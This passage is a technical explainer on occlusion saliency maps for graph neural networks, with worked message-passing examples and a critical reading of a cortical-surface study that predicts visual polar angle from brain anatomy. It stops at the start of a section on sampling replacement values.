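# Occlusion-based saliency for graph neural networks: neighbourhood size and occluded area

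## What an occlusion score on a graph measures

Occlusion tests which parts of an input a trained model depends on. It overwrites part of the input with a fixed value, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. The overwritten part is a patch of pixels in an image, and a node or a group of neighbouring nodes in a graph (a set of nodes joined by edges). For a graph, the result is a saliency map with one score per node.

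Graphs can describe molecules (atoms joined by bonds), citation networks, or the surface of the brain once software has divided it into small triangles. Each node has a list of numbers called node features, such as the charge of an atom or the curvature of the brain at one point. A graph neural network computes a prediction from the node features and the edges. The distance a change at one node can travel through the neural network limits what an occlusion score can show.

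### Message passing on four nodes

Most graph neural networks work by message passing. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, brought at least eight earlier models under this one description. In each layer, every node collects a message from each of its neighbours, adds the messages up, and combines the sum with its own current value:

m_v = sum of M(h_v, h_w, e_vw) over all neighbours w of v

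new h_v = U(h_v, m_v)

Here h_v is the current value at node v, which starts out as the node's features, and e_vw holds any features of the edge between v and w. Training fits the functions M and U.

Suppose four nodes in a row, A–B–C–D, each have one feature, with values 2, 4, 6 and 8. Each message is half the neighbour's value, and the update adds the messages to the node's own value. After one layer, A holds 2 + 4/2 = 4, B holds 4 + (2 + 6)/2 = 8, C holds 6 + (4 + 8)/2 = 12, and D holds 8 + 6/2 = 11. A real network has a long list of numbers at each node and nonlinear steps such as the ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, but information takes the same route through the graph.

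After one layer, A's new value depends only on A and B. The second layer adds half of B's new value to A's, giving 4 + 8/2 = 8. B's new value already includes some of C, so in terms of the original features, A's value is now 1.25 × A + 1 × B + 0.25 × C. D only contributes after a third layer, with a weight of 0.125.

Each layer moves information across one edge, so L layers move it across at most L edges (*DGL-LifeSci*, 2021). The nodes that can affect a given output make up its receptive field. Nodes within this field can affect the output by very different amounts, as the weights 1.25, 1 and 0.25 show.

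Networks also differ in their output. Some make a prediction at every node. A model of the cortical surface, for instance, may predict which direction in the visual field each point responds to. Others make one prediction for the whole graph, such as the energy of a molecule. These need an extra step, which Gilmer and colleagues call the readout, to combine the node values into one result that does not depend on the order of the nodes. If the readout is a plain sum, the values of the four nodes after two layers give 8 + 16 + 21.5 + 17 = 62.5, and every node is in the receptive field of the output however few layers the network has.

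Node and graph classifiers also convert their raw scores into probabilities, so an occlusion can lower the raw score and barely change the probability. Suppose an occlusion lowers the raw score by 1.5. With the usual sigmoid function, the probability falls from 0.68 to 0.32 if the raw score started at 0.75, but only from 0.9997 to 0.9985 if it started at 8.

### From a grey square to a set of nodes

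Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether an image classifier was locating the object in a picture or just using the surroundings. They moved a grey square over the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball" if the ball was still in view.

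In their picture of a car, the strongest feature map in the network's top convolutional layer responded to text on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. A strong response inside a network is therefore not a reliable guide to what the output depends on, whereas occlusion measures the output directly.

In their review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) write the score as f(x) − f(x ⊙ (1 − m)), where the mask m is 1 on the patch to remove and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying by zero is one way of removing something. For a graph, let x stand for the features of all the nodes, S for the set of nodes to occlude, and c for the replacement value. Then

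Δ(S) = f(x) − f(x with the features in S replaced by c)

Occlusion leaves the edges in place, so an occluded node still sends messages, now computed from c, and still relays what it receives. In the example, C's value still reaches A through B in the second layer when B is set to zero. *GraphSVX* (2021), an explanation method for graph networks, instead isolates the node to remove its effect entirely.

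The formula leaves many choices open, and a four-node graph shows how much the score depends on them. After two layers, the value at A is 8. The table shows the effect on this value of occluding one node at a time, first with c = 0 and then with c = 5, the mean of the four features. It also gives the gradient, the rate at which A's value changes with each feature.

| Occluded node | Feature | Gradient | Δ with c = 0 | Δ with c = 5 |
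|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.25 | 2.5 | −3.75 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 4 | −1 |
| C | 6 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B matters most when the replacement value is zero, but A matters most when it is the mean. A's score also changes sign, because the mean, 5, is higher than A's original value. The network is the same in both columns. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) defines occlusion with a baseline value for each input variable, and zero is just one possible setting.

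An occlusion score also depends on how it treats the sign of the change. In a graph example, *Explain Graph Neural Networks to Understand Weighted Graph Features in Node Classification* (2020) scores a feature by how far the probability of the true class drops without it, and sets any negative result to zero. A feature that was misleading the network therefore gets the same score as one that did nothing. Taking the absolute change would keep the misleading feature on the saliency map but would not show whether it raised or lowered the probability. For a prediction such as an angle, where neither direction is better, the absolute change is the natural choice.

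The score also depends on which outputs are included. Replacing C by zero lowers the final value at A by 1.5, at B by 6, at C by 9 and at D by 6, so C's score is 5.625 averaged over all four nodes but 1.5 at A alone. A node's distance from the scored region matters as well as its content. D is three hops from A and the network has two layers, so D scores zero in every column of the table and would do so whatever number it held.

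The last choice is the size of S. S can be a single node or a k-hop neighbourhood, which consists of a node and every node reachable from it in at most k edges.

### Occlusion and gradients

Gradient saliency, the obvious alternative to occlusion, uses the derivative of the output with respect to each input feature. It takes much less compute, because one backward pass through the network gives the derivatives for every node, while occlusion needs a separate run for each set of nodes it tests. But a derivative describes the effect of an infinitesimal change to the input rather than the finite change that occlusion makes.

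Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) state in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that, with a zero baseline, the occlusion score of a single feature equals its value times the average gradient as the feature runs from zero to that value. They illustrate the difference between the gradient and the occlusion score with two investments, one of 100,000 that returns 1.05 per unit and one of 1,000 that returns 10 per unit. The small investment has the larger gradient, so any additional money should go there, but the large one accounts for 105,000 of the final 115,000. Similarly, in the table above, A has the steepest gradient, but B has the larger effect when set to zero.

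Gradients have two further problems in deep networks. The first is saturation, which Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020) describe in their survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*. Where the output has levelled off, the gradient is close to zero even for the inputs that brought it to that level. The second is noise. When Samek and colleagues fed an image network successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, the gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster from frame to frame than the score did. Occlusion is less affected by both problems because it makes a large change to the input, though a saturated output can barely respond even to a large change, as the sigmoid example shows.

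For node features in a linear network, the gradient times the difference between the feature and c equals Δ, as each row of the table shows. Ancona and colleagues prove that occlusion coincides, for linear models, with the gradient-based methods they study, all of which include this multiplication by the input.

Edges are harder, and *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Mishne and colleagues, 2025) examines them. Put a weight w on the link between A and B, where w = 1 is the original link. After two layers the value at A is 2 + 5.5w + 0.5w². Removing the link reduces this from 8 to 2, a change of 6, but the gradient at w = 1 is 6.5. Occlusion and the gradient disagree even though the network is linear in its features, because some of A's own value crosses the link to B in the first layer and returns over it in the second, which produces the squared term.

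Occlusion and gradient give the same scores if we treat each use of the link separately. Both give 4 for passing B's value to A in the second layer, 2 for passing it in the first layer, and 0.5 for passing A's value to B in the first layer. He, Mishne and colleagues prove that layer-by-layer edge gradients are equivalent to layer-by-layer edge occlusion in any linear graph network.

The result for networks with ReLUs is weaker. If every ReLU unit is active independently and with the same probability, the network behaves linearly in expectation. This assumption is strong, and equality in expectation does not guarantee agreement on any particular prediction. In a synthetic experiment, however, layerwise gradients and layerwise occlusion were very similar in every layer of a four-layer network that had to predict each node's distance from the nearest infected node.

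A further experiment in the same work shows that, in graph classification, the gradient at an edge's original weight is a poor guide to the effect of removing the edge. The researchers lowered the weight of each edge from 1 to 0 in small steps and checked whether its gradient changed sign along the way. Almost all gradients did in graph classification, compared with few in node classification. The theory also considers edges one at a time, as the researchers point out, so it doesn't justify using gradients in place of an occlusion that writes a constant over the features of dozens of nodes at once.

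### Why single nodes give a weak signal

Occluding nodes one by one is the natural way to measure what each contributes. Wang, Li and Hu (2021), in *Graph convolutional network for fMRI analysis based on connectivity neighborhood*, did this with a network for functional MRI, a type of scan that tracks brain activity through blood oxygen. The nodes were brain regions, and edges ran from each region to the k regions whose activity correlated with it most strongly, so k is a number of neighbours, not hops. One version of the network was meant to identify which of 100 people a scan came from, using 236 regions. Another was meant to distinguish people with autism from controls in a dataset of 1,057 people.

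A region's occlusion score is the fall in the trained network's accuracy when that region alone is set to zero. The falls were small. For identifying people, the largest was 2.9%, on the sparsest graph (k = 3), compared with 0.6% on the densest (k = 20). Zeroing some regions did not reduce accuracy. For autism, the figures for the same two graphs were 7.5% and 6.0%.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a region's functional neighbours may make up for its missing values. Accuracy fell less on denser graphs, which fits this explanation because a region with more neighbours has more possible substitutes. This does not prove the explanation, because each value of k also meant a differently trained network. The falls are also small partly because accuracy changes only when a predicted label changes, so a network can become much less confident in a correct answer without any effect on the score.

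The layers in this network took, for each learned feature, the maximum over a region's neighbours, so one neighbour could compensate for the occlusion of another. Suppose a node has two neighbours that both hold 6. Occluding either one with zero leaves the maximum at 6, so Δ = 0 for each, but occluding both gives Δ = 6. A map of single-node scores would mark both neighbours as irrelevant, even though together they determine the result.

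Layers that average have a different problem: they dilute each node's contribution. If every node averages over six neighbours, each neighbour supplies a sixth of the message, and a node two hops away with only one path to the output supplies a thirty-sixth. That node may hold useful information and still have little effect on the output by itself.

Researchers working on images met the same difficulty earlier. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) expected a network to be fairly robust to the loss of one pixel, so they removed overlapping square patches and gave each pixel the average score of the patches that contained it. Ancona and colleagues compared methods on handwritten digits by deleting pixels in the order each method ranked them. The ranking from single-pixel occlusion had the bigger effect at first, but after about 20 pixels it was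 overtaken by the ranking from a method that averages gradients over the whole input at once. They explain that no single pixel is prominent among several white ones, but deleting several together makes the score drop.

They also tested whether single-feature scores add up. They drew random sets of features of increasing size, summed the individual occlusion scores in each set, and compared the sum with the effect of deleting the whole set. In every experiment, the correlation fell steadily as the sets grew. One therefore cannot find the effect of a neighbourhood by scoring its nodes one at a time and adding the scores. Shapley values, which average over many combinations of removed parts, are one way to address this, but they take a lot of computation.

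Graph studies also attribute flat maps to redundancy, though not always convincingly. *NuGraph2 with Explainability* (Voetberg, Grizzi and colleagues, 2025) used learned edge masks, not node occlusion, to try to explain a network that classifies particle traces in neutrino detectors. The importance scores were nearly uniform, which the paper attributes to redundant connections. But keeping only the edges that the mask marked as important hurt the prediction about as much as deleting them did, with scores of roughly 0.96 out of 1 for both. If the edges simply duplicated one another, neither step should have done much damage. The paper's pruning tests are better evidence of redundancy, because capping the number of edges per node did not reduce performance.

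The usual remedy on graphs is to occlude a k-hop neighbourhood and assign the resulting change to the node at its centre. This detects nodes that can substitute for each other, provided they are close together, and combines effects too small to detect one node at a time. But the score then measures the effect of a set of nodes, and these sets differ in size. In the four-node row, the one-hop neighbourhood of A contains two nodes and that of B contains three. Occluding A's neighbourhood with zero changes the output at A by 6.5, and occluding B's changes it by 8. B therefore scores higher, although the two sets differ only in that B's also includes C.

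## Computing a saliency map: the cortical-surface study

In *An explainability framework for cortical surface-based deep learning*, Ribeiro, Bollmann and colleagues (2022) occluded neighbourhoods on a mesh of the human visual cortex. Their graph network predicts brain function from brain anatomy at every vertex (node) of the mesh, and they wanted to know which parts of the anatomy the predictions depend on. None of the graph explanation methods they reviewed suited a network that predicts a number at each node, so they adapted Zeiler and Fergus's procedure, occluding a vertex and its k-hop neighbourhood instead of covering part of an image with a grey square.

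### Predicting a visual map from anatomy

The visual cortex, at the back of the brain, contains several maps of the visual field. Neighbouring points on the cortex respond to neighbouring points in the field, which is called retinotopy. The polar angle of a point in the visual field is its direction from the centre of gaze, like that of a clock hand. A polar angle map gives the polar angle to which each point on the cortex responds most strongly.

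To measure such a map, researchers scan a person's brain activity while they watch rotating wedges, expanding rings and moving bars. This is slow and expensive, but the map can also be estimated from anatomy. In V1, the first visual area, the horizontal line through the centre of gaze is represented deep inside a fold called the calcarine sulcus. The upper bank of the fold represents the lower half of the visual field and the lower bank represents the upper half, as Ribeiro, Benson and Puckett (2025) describe in their review *Human retinotopic mapping*.

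Earlier methods predicted the map from anatomy by fitting a template to each person's folds. A template can shift and stretch the map but cannot rearrange it, so it cannot reproduce the break that some people's maps have in the dorsal (upper) portion of early visual cortex (areas V1, V2 and V3). Ribeiro and colleagues had already trained a graph network that could predict some of these unusual maps. The 2022 study investigates which anatomical features make that possible, so it scores changes in the prediction only in the dorsal portion of early visual cortex.

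The data came from 181 adults aged 22 to 35 in the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain scans. The researchers used 161 people for training, 10 for choosing among trained networks and 10 for testing. Each vertex has two features. Curvature describes how the cortex folds at that point, and the myelin value estimates the insulation around nerve fibres from the ratio of two kinds of MRI image.

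The study uses 3,267 of the 32,492 vertices in a standard mesh of the left hemisphere, enough to cover V1, V2, V3 and 18 higher visual areas. It reports 18,998 edges, which must include both directions of each link, since a triangular mesh of this size can have at most about 9,800 links. Each vertex therefore has 5.8 neighbours on average.

Every participant has the same mesh, and only the features differ. A given vertex therefore marks the corresponding place in all 181 brains, so scores can be averaged across participants at each vertex.

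### The network and its reach

The network has 12 message-passing layers that use spline convolution. Each layer weights a neighbour's values according to the neighbour's position relative to the vertex, using a smooth function built from splines (polynomial pieces joined end to end). The number of values per vertex rises to 32 in the middle of the network and falls to one, the predicted angle, at the end.

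With 12 layers, the receptive field of each prediction extends 12 edges, so a 10-hop occlusion can change predictions only within 22 edges of its centre. The design therefore builds in some reliance on nearby anatomy, and a saliency map can only show how the network uses the anatomy within the receptive field.

The training loss compares predicted and measured angles at each vertex. It is quadratic for errors below 1 and linear above that, which limits the influence of large errors. It also gives less weight to vertices with unreliable brain scan measurements.

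Angles need care because 359° and 1° are almost the same direction. The left hemisphere represents the right half of the visual field, which runs from 270° to 360° and then from 0° to 90°, so the jump from 360° to 0° falls in the middle of the range. Ribeiro and colleagues shifted the angles before training to move the jump out of that range, and shifted them back afterwards.

The researchers trained five networks with the same settings but different random starting weights. For the main analysis, they kept the one with the smallest average error in V1, V2 and V3 on the 10 people set aside for this choice.

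### The procedure step by step

The saliency map takes a trained network and the 10 test participants, and no further training:

1. Run the network on each participant's intact features and store the predicted angle at every vertex.
2. Choose a target vertex v from the 1,098 vertices of V1, V2 and V3.
3. Find the k-hop neighbourhood of v (v alone if k = 0).
4. Replace the curvature of every vertex in the neighbourhood with 0.027 and its myelin value with 1.439. These are the means over all vertices and all training participants. Leave the edges and all other features as they are.
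5. Run the network again on each participant.
6. At each vertex, take the difference between the intact and the new prediction.
7. Average the differences over the vertices of the dorsal early visual cortex, and then over the 10 participants.
8. Store the result as the saliency score of v, and return to step 2 until every target vertex has a score.

The difference in step 6 is the smaller of the two angles between the predictions. For angles a and b in radians,

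d(a, b) = min(|a − b|, |a − b + 2π|, |a − b − 2π|)

so predictions of 350° and 10° differ by 20° and not by 340°. If R is the scored region, S(v, k) the occluded neighbourhood and x_p the features of participant p, the whole procedure computes

score(v) = average over p and over u in R of d( f_u(x_p), f_u(x_p with S(v, k) occluded) )

where f_u is the prediction at vertex u.

One map takes 1,098 × 10 = 10,980 forward passes, plus 10 for the intact predictions. Scoring all 3,267 vertices would take 32,670, so Ribeiro and colleagues limited the targets to early visual cortex. The number of passes does not depend on k, because the network always processes the whole mesh, but each additional value of k requires a new set of passes. Ribeiro and colleagues also made separate maps for myelin alone and curvature alone, and repeated all three maps for each of the five networks, for a total of about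 165,000 passes. This is manageable because the network has at most 32 values per vertex and the passes can run in parallel.

Averaging in step 7 hides how the change is distributed across vertices. An occlusion that turns the predicted angle by 20° at a tenth of the scored vertices and leaves the rest unchanged scores 2°, the same as one that turns it by 2° at all of them. Steps 1 to 8 also do not use the measured map, so the score measures change in the prediction, not error. An occlusion that corrected a bad prediction would raise the score as much as one that spoiled a good prediction.

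A more serious problem is that the score does not isolate differences between people, which were the subject of the study. People vary a lot in the scored region, but the two constants are means over the whole mesh, so writing them over a neighbourhood erases the folds that everyone has there along with each person's departures from them. A vertex can therefore score highly because the predictions depend on the shared pattern, even if it contributes nothing to the differences between people's maps.

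### Which vertices mattered

The main map uses k = 10. On a regular triangular mesh, where each vertex has six neighbours, a k-hop neighbourhood contains 1 + 3k(k + 1) vertices, or 331 for k = 10. This is about a tenth of the mesh. Neighbourhoods cut off by the mesh's edge contain somewhat fewer vertices.

The highest scores were in the more dorsal part of early visual cortex, the same place as the scored predictions. In two test participants shown as examples, occluding the neighbourhood of the highest-scoring vertex made the predicted maps in the dorsal region visibly less accurate, but occluding the neighbourhood of the lowest-scoring vertex hardly affected them. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the network relies on "colocalized" anatomy, meaning anatomy at the location of the prediction.

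The example maps are useful because they compare the predictions with the measured angles, which the saliency score does not do. The conclusion about location is harder to assess, because the network's limited reach alone would produce a similar pattern. A neighbourhood in the middle of the scored region is within 12 edges of many scored vertices, while one at the far end of V1 may not be within 12 edges of any. Even a network that used all the anatomy within its reach equally would therefore produce a map that peaks over the scored region. Differences between vertices at similar distances from that region would be better evidence about the anatomy itself.

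### Neighbourhood size and the rest of the mesh

Ribeiro and colleagues then varied k, using the vertices of the dorsal early visual cortex as centres and averaging their scores at each size. Occluding a few vertices had little effect, and the average score rose as the neighbourhood grew.

They also ran the reverse experiment, leaving the neighbourhood (the inner region) intact and occluding everything outside it (the outer region). The outer region extends to the edge of the mesh, so it is very large when k is small and shrinks as k grows. The scores for occluding it fell as it shrank. As Ribeiro and colleagues point out, the score followed the size of the occluded area in both experiments.

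The two curves cross at about k = 18. Above that size, occluding the neighbourhood changes the predictions more than occluding the rest of the mesh does. At roughly the same size, the neighbourhood starts to cover the whole dorsal region, so occluding it removes all the anatomy there, while occluding the rest of the mesh removes none. Ribeiro and colleagues take the crossing as further evidence that the network predicts local angles from local features.

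Counting vertices partly supports them. If the score depended only on area, the curves would cross where the two parts had the same number of vertices, about 1,630 each. But an 18-hop neighbourhood has at most 1,027 vertices, less than a third of the mesh. So on average, a vertex in or near the scored region affects the predictions more than a vertex elsewhere.

Distance explains some of the difference here too. The rest of the mesh includes hundreds of vertices more than 12 edges from the scored region, which add to the occluded area but cannot change the score. One would expect the crossing from a network with short reach, whether or not the dorsal anatomy is especially informative.

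Scores at k = 10 and k = 18 are on different scales, so scores in the main map mean little without the value of k. The procedure also does not correct for the smaller neighbourhoods near the edge of the mesh.

### Myelin and curvature

Ribeiro and colleagues compared the two features by replacing only one at a time in step 4. Occluding both gave the highest scores, followed by occluding myelin alone and then curvature alone. All three scores rose with neighbourhood size. The researchers infer that the network relies more on myelin in this region, and that neither feature is redundant because removing either one changes the predictions.

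The second inference does not follow, because occlusion shows that a trained network uses a feature, not that the task requires it. If two features carry the same information and a network averages them, occluding either one changes the output, even though a network trained on only one of them could do equally well. Direct evidence comes from a later version of the retinotopy network, which has curvature as its only input and predicts the maps of the same test set about as well as the version with both features.

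The ranking of myelin above curvature is more plausible as a claim about one trained network, but it still depends on the constants. If the myelin values in this region lie further from their overall mean than the curvature values do, relative to the network's sensitivity to each, then replacing them is a larger intervention. The difference was also small in Ribeiro and colleagues' retraining experiments, and they warn that random starting weights could account for it.

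### Agreement between five networks

Ribeiro and colleagues checked whether their saliency maps depended on the networks' random starting weights, because maps that changed completely with those weights would be of little use for understanding how anatomy relates to function. They computed maps for all five networks and correlated every pair. The mean correlation was 0.987 when they occluded both features, 0.988 for myelin and 0.989 for curvature, with standard deviations below 0.01.

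These values are very high, and they rule out the possibility that the main map is an accident of one training run. But part of the agreement comes from the procedure. The 10-hop neighbourhoods of two adjacent vertices in the middle of a regular mesh share 310 of their 331 vertices, so adjacent scores are bound to be similar and every map is smooth. All five networks also have the same reach, scored region and mesh, so their maps will tend to peak in the same area. A sixth map, from an untrained network with random weights, would help to show how much of the correlation comes from geometry.

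A correlation also ignores overall scale. Two networks could produce maps with a correlation of 1 even if one of them reacted twice as strongly to every occlusion.

### Two tests by retraining

A consistent map can still be wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues had no ground truth for which vertices the network should use, so they tested the map indirectly by training new networks without some of the information the map marks as important. For each condition, they trained five networks and kept the one with the lowest error on the 10 people set aside for this selection.

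The first test replaces features in the whole dorsal early visual cortex with constants during training. The researchers reasoned that if local anatomy is necessary, the new network should be unable to learn accurate maps there. The second test leaves the features intact but removes the dorsal vertices from the loss, so the network never learns from the measured angles in that region. They expected the second test to reduce accuracy more.

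| Training condition | Curvature in dorsal region | Myelin in dorsal region | Dorsal angles in the loss | Error in dorsal region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | real | real | yes | baseline |
| Constant | constant | constant | yes | similar to baseline |
| Constant curvature | constant | real | yes | similar to baseline |
| Constant myelin | real | constant | yes | similar to baseline |
| Masked vertices | real | real | no | much larger |

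The first test went against their hypothesis on the measure they had specified. A network given no anatomical information from the dorsal region predicted the region's angles about as accurately as a network given all of it. The features with the highest saliency are therefore not necessary for ordinary accuracy. The saliency map could still be right about the original network, because a retrained network can learn to use other information, such as the anatomy just outside the region or simply the typical angle at each location.

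To measure how much the predictions varied between people, Ribeiro and colleagues then compared each test participant's predicted map with those of the other nine and averaged the differences. The predicted maps were more alike when both features were held constant. The network with real myelin and constant curvature gave slightly more individual maps than the one with real curvature and constant myelin, which matches the feature ranking from occlusion. Ribeiro and colleagues think this supports the saliency map because they consider the lost variation to be real variation between people.

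This is weaker support than it seems. If every participant has the same constants in a region, the network has less information to distinguish them, so its predictions there will tend to converge regardless of what it would otherwise have learned. At a vertex more than 12 edges inside such a region, the predictions would have to be identical. Greater variety between predicted maps could also come from noise in the features rather than greater accuracy. One could test this by subtracting the group average from each person's measured map and checking whether the network predicts what remains.

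The second test produced the large increase in error that Ribeiro and colleagues expected. It shows that the network needs measured angles from the dorsal region during training and cannot predict them from what it learns elsewhere. But the test changes the training targets, while the saliency map concerns the input features. A network that made little use of dorsal anatomy and mostly learned the typical angle for each location would also fail if it were trained without those angles.

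Neither test includes a comparison region. Holding the features of an equally large but low-scoring area constant, or leaving its angles out of the loss, could have shown whether the effect was specific to the high-scoring area. As it stands, masking any part of the mesh might produce a similarly large error.

### Later maps of the cortical surface

Most other work with perturbation maps on cortical surfaces concerns brain age, the age that a network predicts from a person's brain scan. Researchers subtract the person's true age from this prediction, and in newborns a negative difference may indicate delayed development. The network outputs one number for the whole brain, so researchers don't need to choose a scored region, and the saliency score of a neighbourhood is the change in predicted age.

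Fawaz, Williams and colleagues (2021) were early users of occlusion on such surfaces. In *Benchmarking Geometric Deep Learning for Cortical Segmentation and Neurodevelopmental Phenotype Prediction*, they compared a range of networks on scans of newborns, with tasks that included predicting age at the time of the scan and age at birth. They assessed each network's accuracy and its dependence on careful alignment of the scans, and used occlusion to judge how interpretable it was.

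Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023) describe a typical network of this kind in *Brain age predicted using graph convolutional neural network explains neurodevelopmental trajectory*. They trained it on cortical thickness, the depth of the folds and the brightness ratio of grey to white matter, from 577 scans of newborns. Its average error was 0.96 weeks. When they replaced the edges of the mesh with random connections, the error rose only to 1.1 weeks, so most of the information about age was in the node features. This suits occlusion, which alters features but not edges.

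The cortical-surface study reduced the mesh from 81,924 vertices to 1,284 to save computing time. Each remaining vertex represents about 64 times as much cortex as before, and one hop covers about eight times the distance. A neighbourhood size from one study therefore cannot be used in another without accounting for mesh resolution.

In *Comparative Evaluation of Interpretation Methods in Surface-Based Age Prediction for Neonates* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024), several of the same researchers used 664 scans to compare two explanation methods, perturbation saliency and regional age prediction. Regional age prediction involves cutting the mesh into pieces that correspond to brain regions and predicting age from each piece. This gives each region a relative brain age, which is the predicted age minus the true age. *Graph-Based Deep Learning for Medical Diagnosis and Analysis* describes the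 same technique in earlier work on premature babies.

Wu and colleagues compared this relative age with a saliency index from the perturbation maps. They also examined structural covariance networks, which link regions whose anatomy varies together across people. They found the saliency index better at identifying the regions that matter for indicating clinical factors, and they recommend perturbation methods for medical data of this kind.

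Regional prediction measures how much a region reveals about age without the rest of the brain, whereas perturbation measures how much a whole-brain network's output changes when that region's features are missing. A region may predict age well and still have low saliency if other regions supply the same information. A link with clinical factors is a good reason to prefer one measure in a hospital, but it is not evidence that the measure correctly identifies what the network uses. That would require testing the maps against the network itself.

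Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SurfGNN*, build the explanation into the network. They argue that methods applied after training can be unreliable on brain data, where samples are small and complex. Their network predicts newborns' age with an average error of 0.83 weeks and scores each node as part of the prediction. The score is the distance between a node's learned values and the average of its neighbours' values, so a node that its neighbours could easily replace scores close to zero.

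This gives separate maps for thickness, fold depth and brightness ratio without extra passes. But a node in a uniform patch of cortex gets a low score even if the patch as a whole is crucial to the prediction. Neighbourhood occlusion can detect such a patch. The scores are also internal to the network, and a large internal value may have little effect on the output, as Zeiler and Fergus found with the text on the car.

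He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) return to region-by-region prediction in *SurfAge-Net*. They argue that a single age for the whole brain hides differences in how fast regions mature, which matter for finding local abnormalities. A regional age is easier to interpret for that purpose than a saliency score because it has a unit and a direction. It can show that a region is two weeks behind, whereas an absolute saliency score shows only that the network is sensitive to that region.

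In adult vision, Ribeiro, Benson and Puckett suggest using explanation methods to investigate unusual retinotopic maps. If a method identified the features behind an odd prediction, researchers could check their location for mesh errors or for blood vessels that distort the measurement. This would require a separate saliency map for each person instead of the average over participants in step 7.

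*Predicting categorical and continuous Alzheimer's disease outcomes from a single MRI scan* (2026) occluded voxels, the small cubes that make up a scan, rather than nodes of a graph, and recorded the increase in the squared error of predicted cognition. The study averaged the maps over the participants with Alzheimer's disease before projecting the result onto a cortical surface. Its score measures lost accuracy, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues measured the change in prediction. The occluded shapes also differ, because the two banks of a fold can be a few millimetres apart in a scan and several centimetres apart along the surface. A block of voxels may therefore cover both banks where a small k-hop neighbourhood covers one.

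*Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* (2026), a survey, notes that occlusion depends on adjacent neighbourhoods and is therefore limited when connections between regions matter. The edges of a cortical mesh join points that are next to each other on the surface, whether or not nerve fibres connect them, so a patch that stays on one bank of a fold leaves out distant regions that work with it. If two distant regions carry the same information about a baby's age, both can have low scores, because the model can still use one when the other is occluded.

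## Choosing the replacement value

A graph network needs a number for every feature of every node, and there is no number that means "absent". Zero curvature, for example, describes flat cortex. An occlusion score therefore compares the real input with one in which the chosen nodes hold the replacement value c, so the comparison depends on c. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) makes the same point about integrated gradients, a method that adds up the gradients between a baseline input and the real one. The user has to choose the baseline in advance, and the choice "fundamentally alters the explanations".

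### Nodes that already hold the replacement value

Suppose a network's output is 10 × A + B, where node A has the feature 3 and node B has the feature 8, so the output is 38. A node's score is how much the output falls when we replace the node's feature with a value c. With c = 0, A scores 30 and B scores 8. With c = 3, A scores 0 and B scores 5. The network still multiplies A by ten, but A's feature already equals c, so occluding A changes nothing. In any weighted sum, the score of a node with feature x is its weight times (x − c).

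Nonlinear networks have the same problem. If every feature of a node equals the replacement value c, the occluded input is identical to the original and the score is zero, however much the network uses that node. This matters most when c is a mean, because many nodes have features close to the mean. For example, if a model predicts that a patient is healthy because their temperature is normal, replacing the temperature with the average does not change the prediction, so the temperature scores zero.

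*GraphSVX* uses this property to save computation. It discards any feature of the explained node whose value lies within a set number of standard deviations of the mean, so only unusual values can appear in the explanation.

When a neighbourhood is occluded, the effects of replacing values above and below the replacement value c can also cancel. For example, if the output is A + B, with A = 2, B = 4 and c = 3, occluding the nodes separately gives scores of −1 and 1, but occluding them together gives a score of 0.

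### Zero and the different means

Zero is the simplest choice, and for some features it is the right one. If the features of a paper in a citation network record which words it contains, zero means that a word is absent. Zero may be impossible for other features, such as the myelin value on the cortical surface, a ratio that is never zero in brain tissue. *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026), which explains models of physical processes on grids and irregular meshes, mentions zero as a baseline only where it is applicable. If researchers standardised the features before training, zero is each feature's training mean.

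Replacing a feature with zero can also make it look less important than it is. *Adaptive Node Feature Selection For Graph Neural Networks* (2025) scores a feature by how much replacing its values at all nodes changes a network's performance. It compares three replacements: the feature's own values shuffled between nodes, zeros, and random noise with the same mean and variance. Zeros remove all of the feature's variation between nodes. In graphs where linked nodes tend to have different labels, less variation can reduce the error of a graph convolutional network, which partly hides the harm from losing the information. The same should apply to any constant, including the mean, since every constant removes the variation.

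Ribeiro and colleagues used the training mean, which lies within the range of each feature. But a node with the mean value of every feature may not resemble any real node. If the features encode atom type, for example, the mean represents a blend of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen in the proportions of the dataset.

Some researchers use the mean of the individual input instead. Chen, Ishikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Deep-Learning-Based Group Pointwise Spatial Mapping of Structure to Function in Glaucoma*, did this with three-dimensional eye scans, not graphs. Their network predicts a person's sensitivity to light at 52 points of the visual field. They replaced blocks of 4 × 4 × 4 voxels with the mean intensity of the same scan and recorded the absolute change in the prediction at each point. Using each scan's own mean accounts for differences in overall brightness, but c then varies between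 scans, so a group average combines slightly different interventions. Their group maps agreed well with an established map of the optic nerve, which supports the procedure as a whole, but another constant might have worked equally well.

Replacing a patch with its own mean removes the detail within the patch but keeps its local level and its sum. If a network responds only to the total over a patch, every patch scores zero. For a single node the patch mean is the node's own value, so a map with k = 0 would be blank. As k grows, the patch mean moves towards the mean of the whole graph, which makes scores at different radii hard to compare. The patch mean is useful for testing whether a network uses fine detail within a patch, but not for testing whether it uses the patch at all.

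When all inputs share one mesh, another option is to replace each occluded vertex's value with the mean at that vertex over the training participants. The occluded patch then has average anatomy, with the main folds roughly in their usual places. The score measures how much the prediction depends on this person's differences from the average, which is closer to the aim of the cortical-surface study. This option does not work for molecules or citation networks, because their nodes do not correspond from one graph to the next.

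### Sampling values from the data

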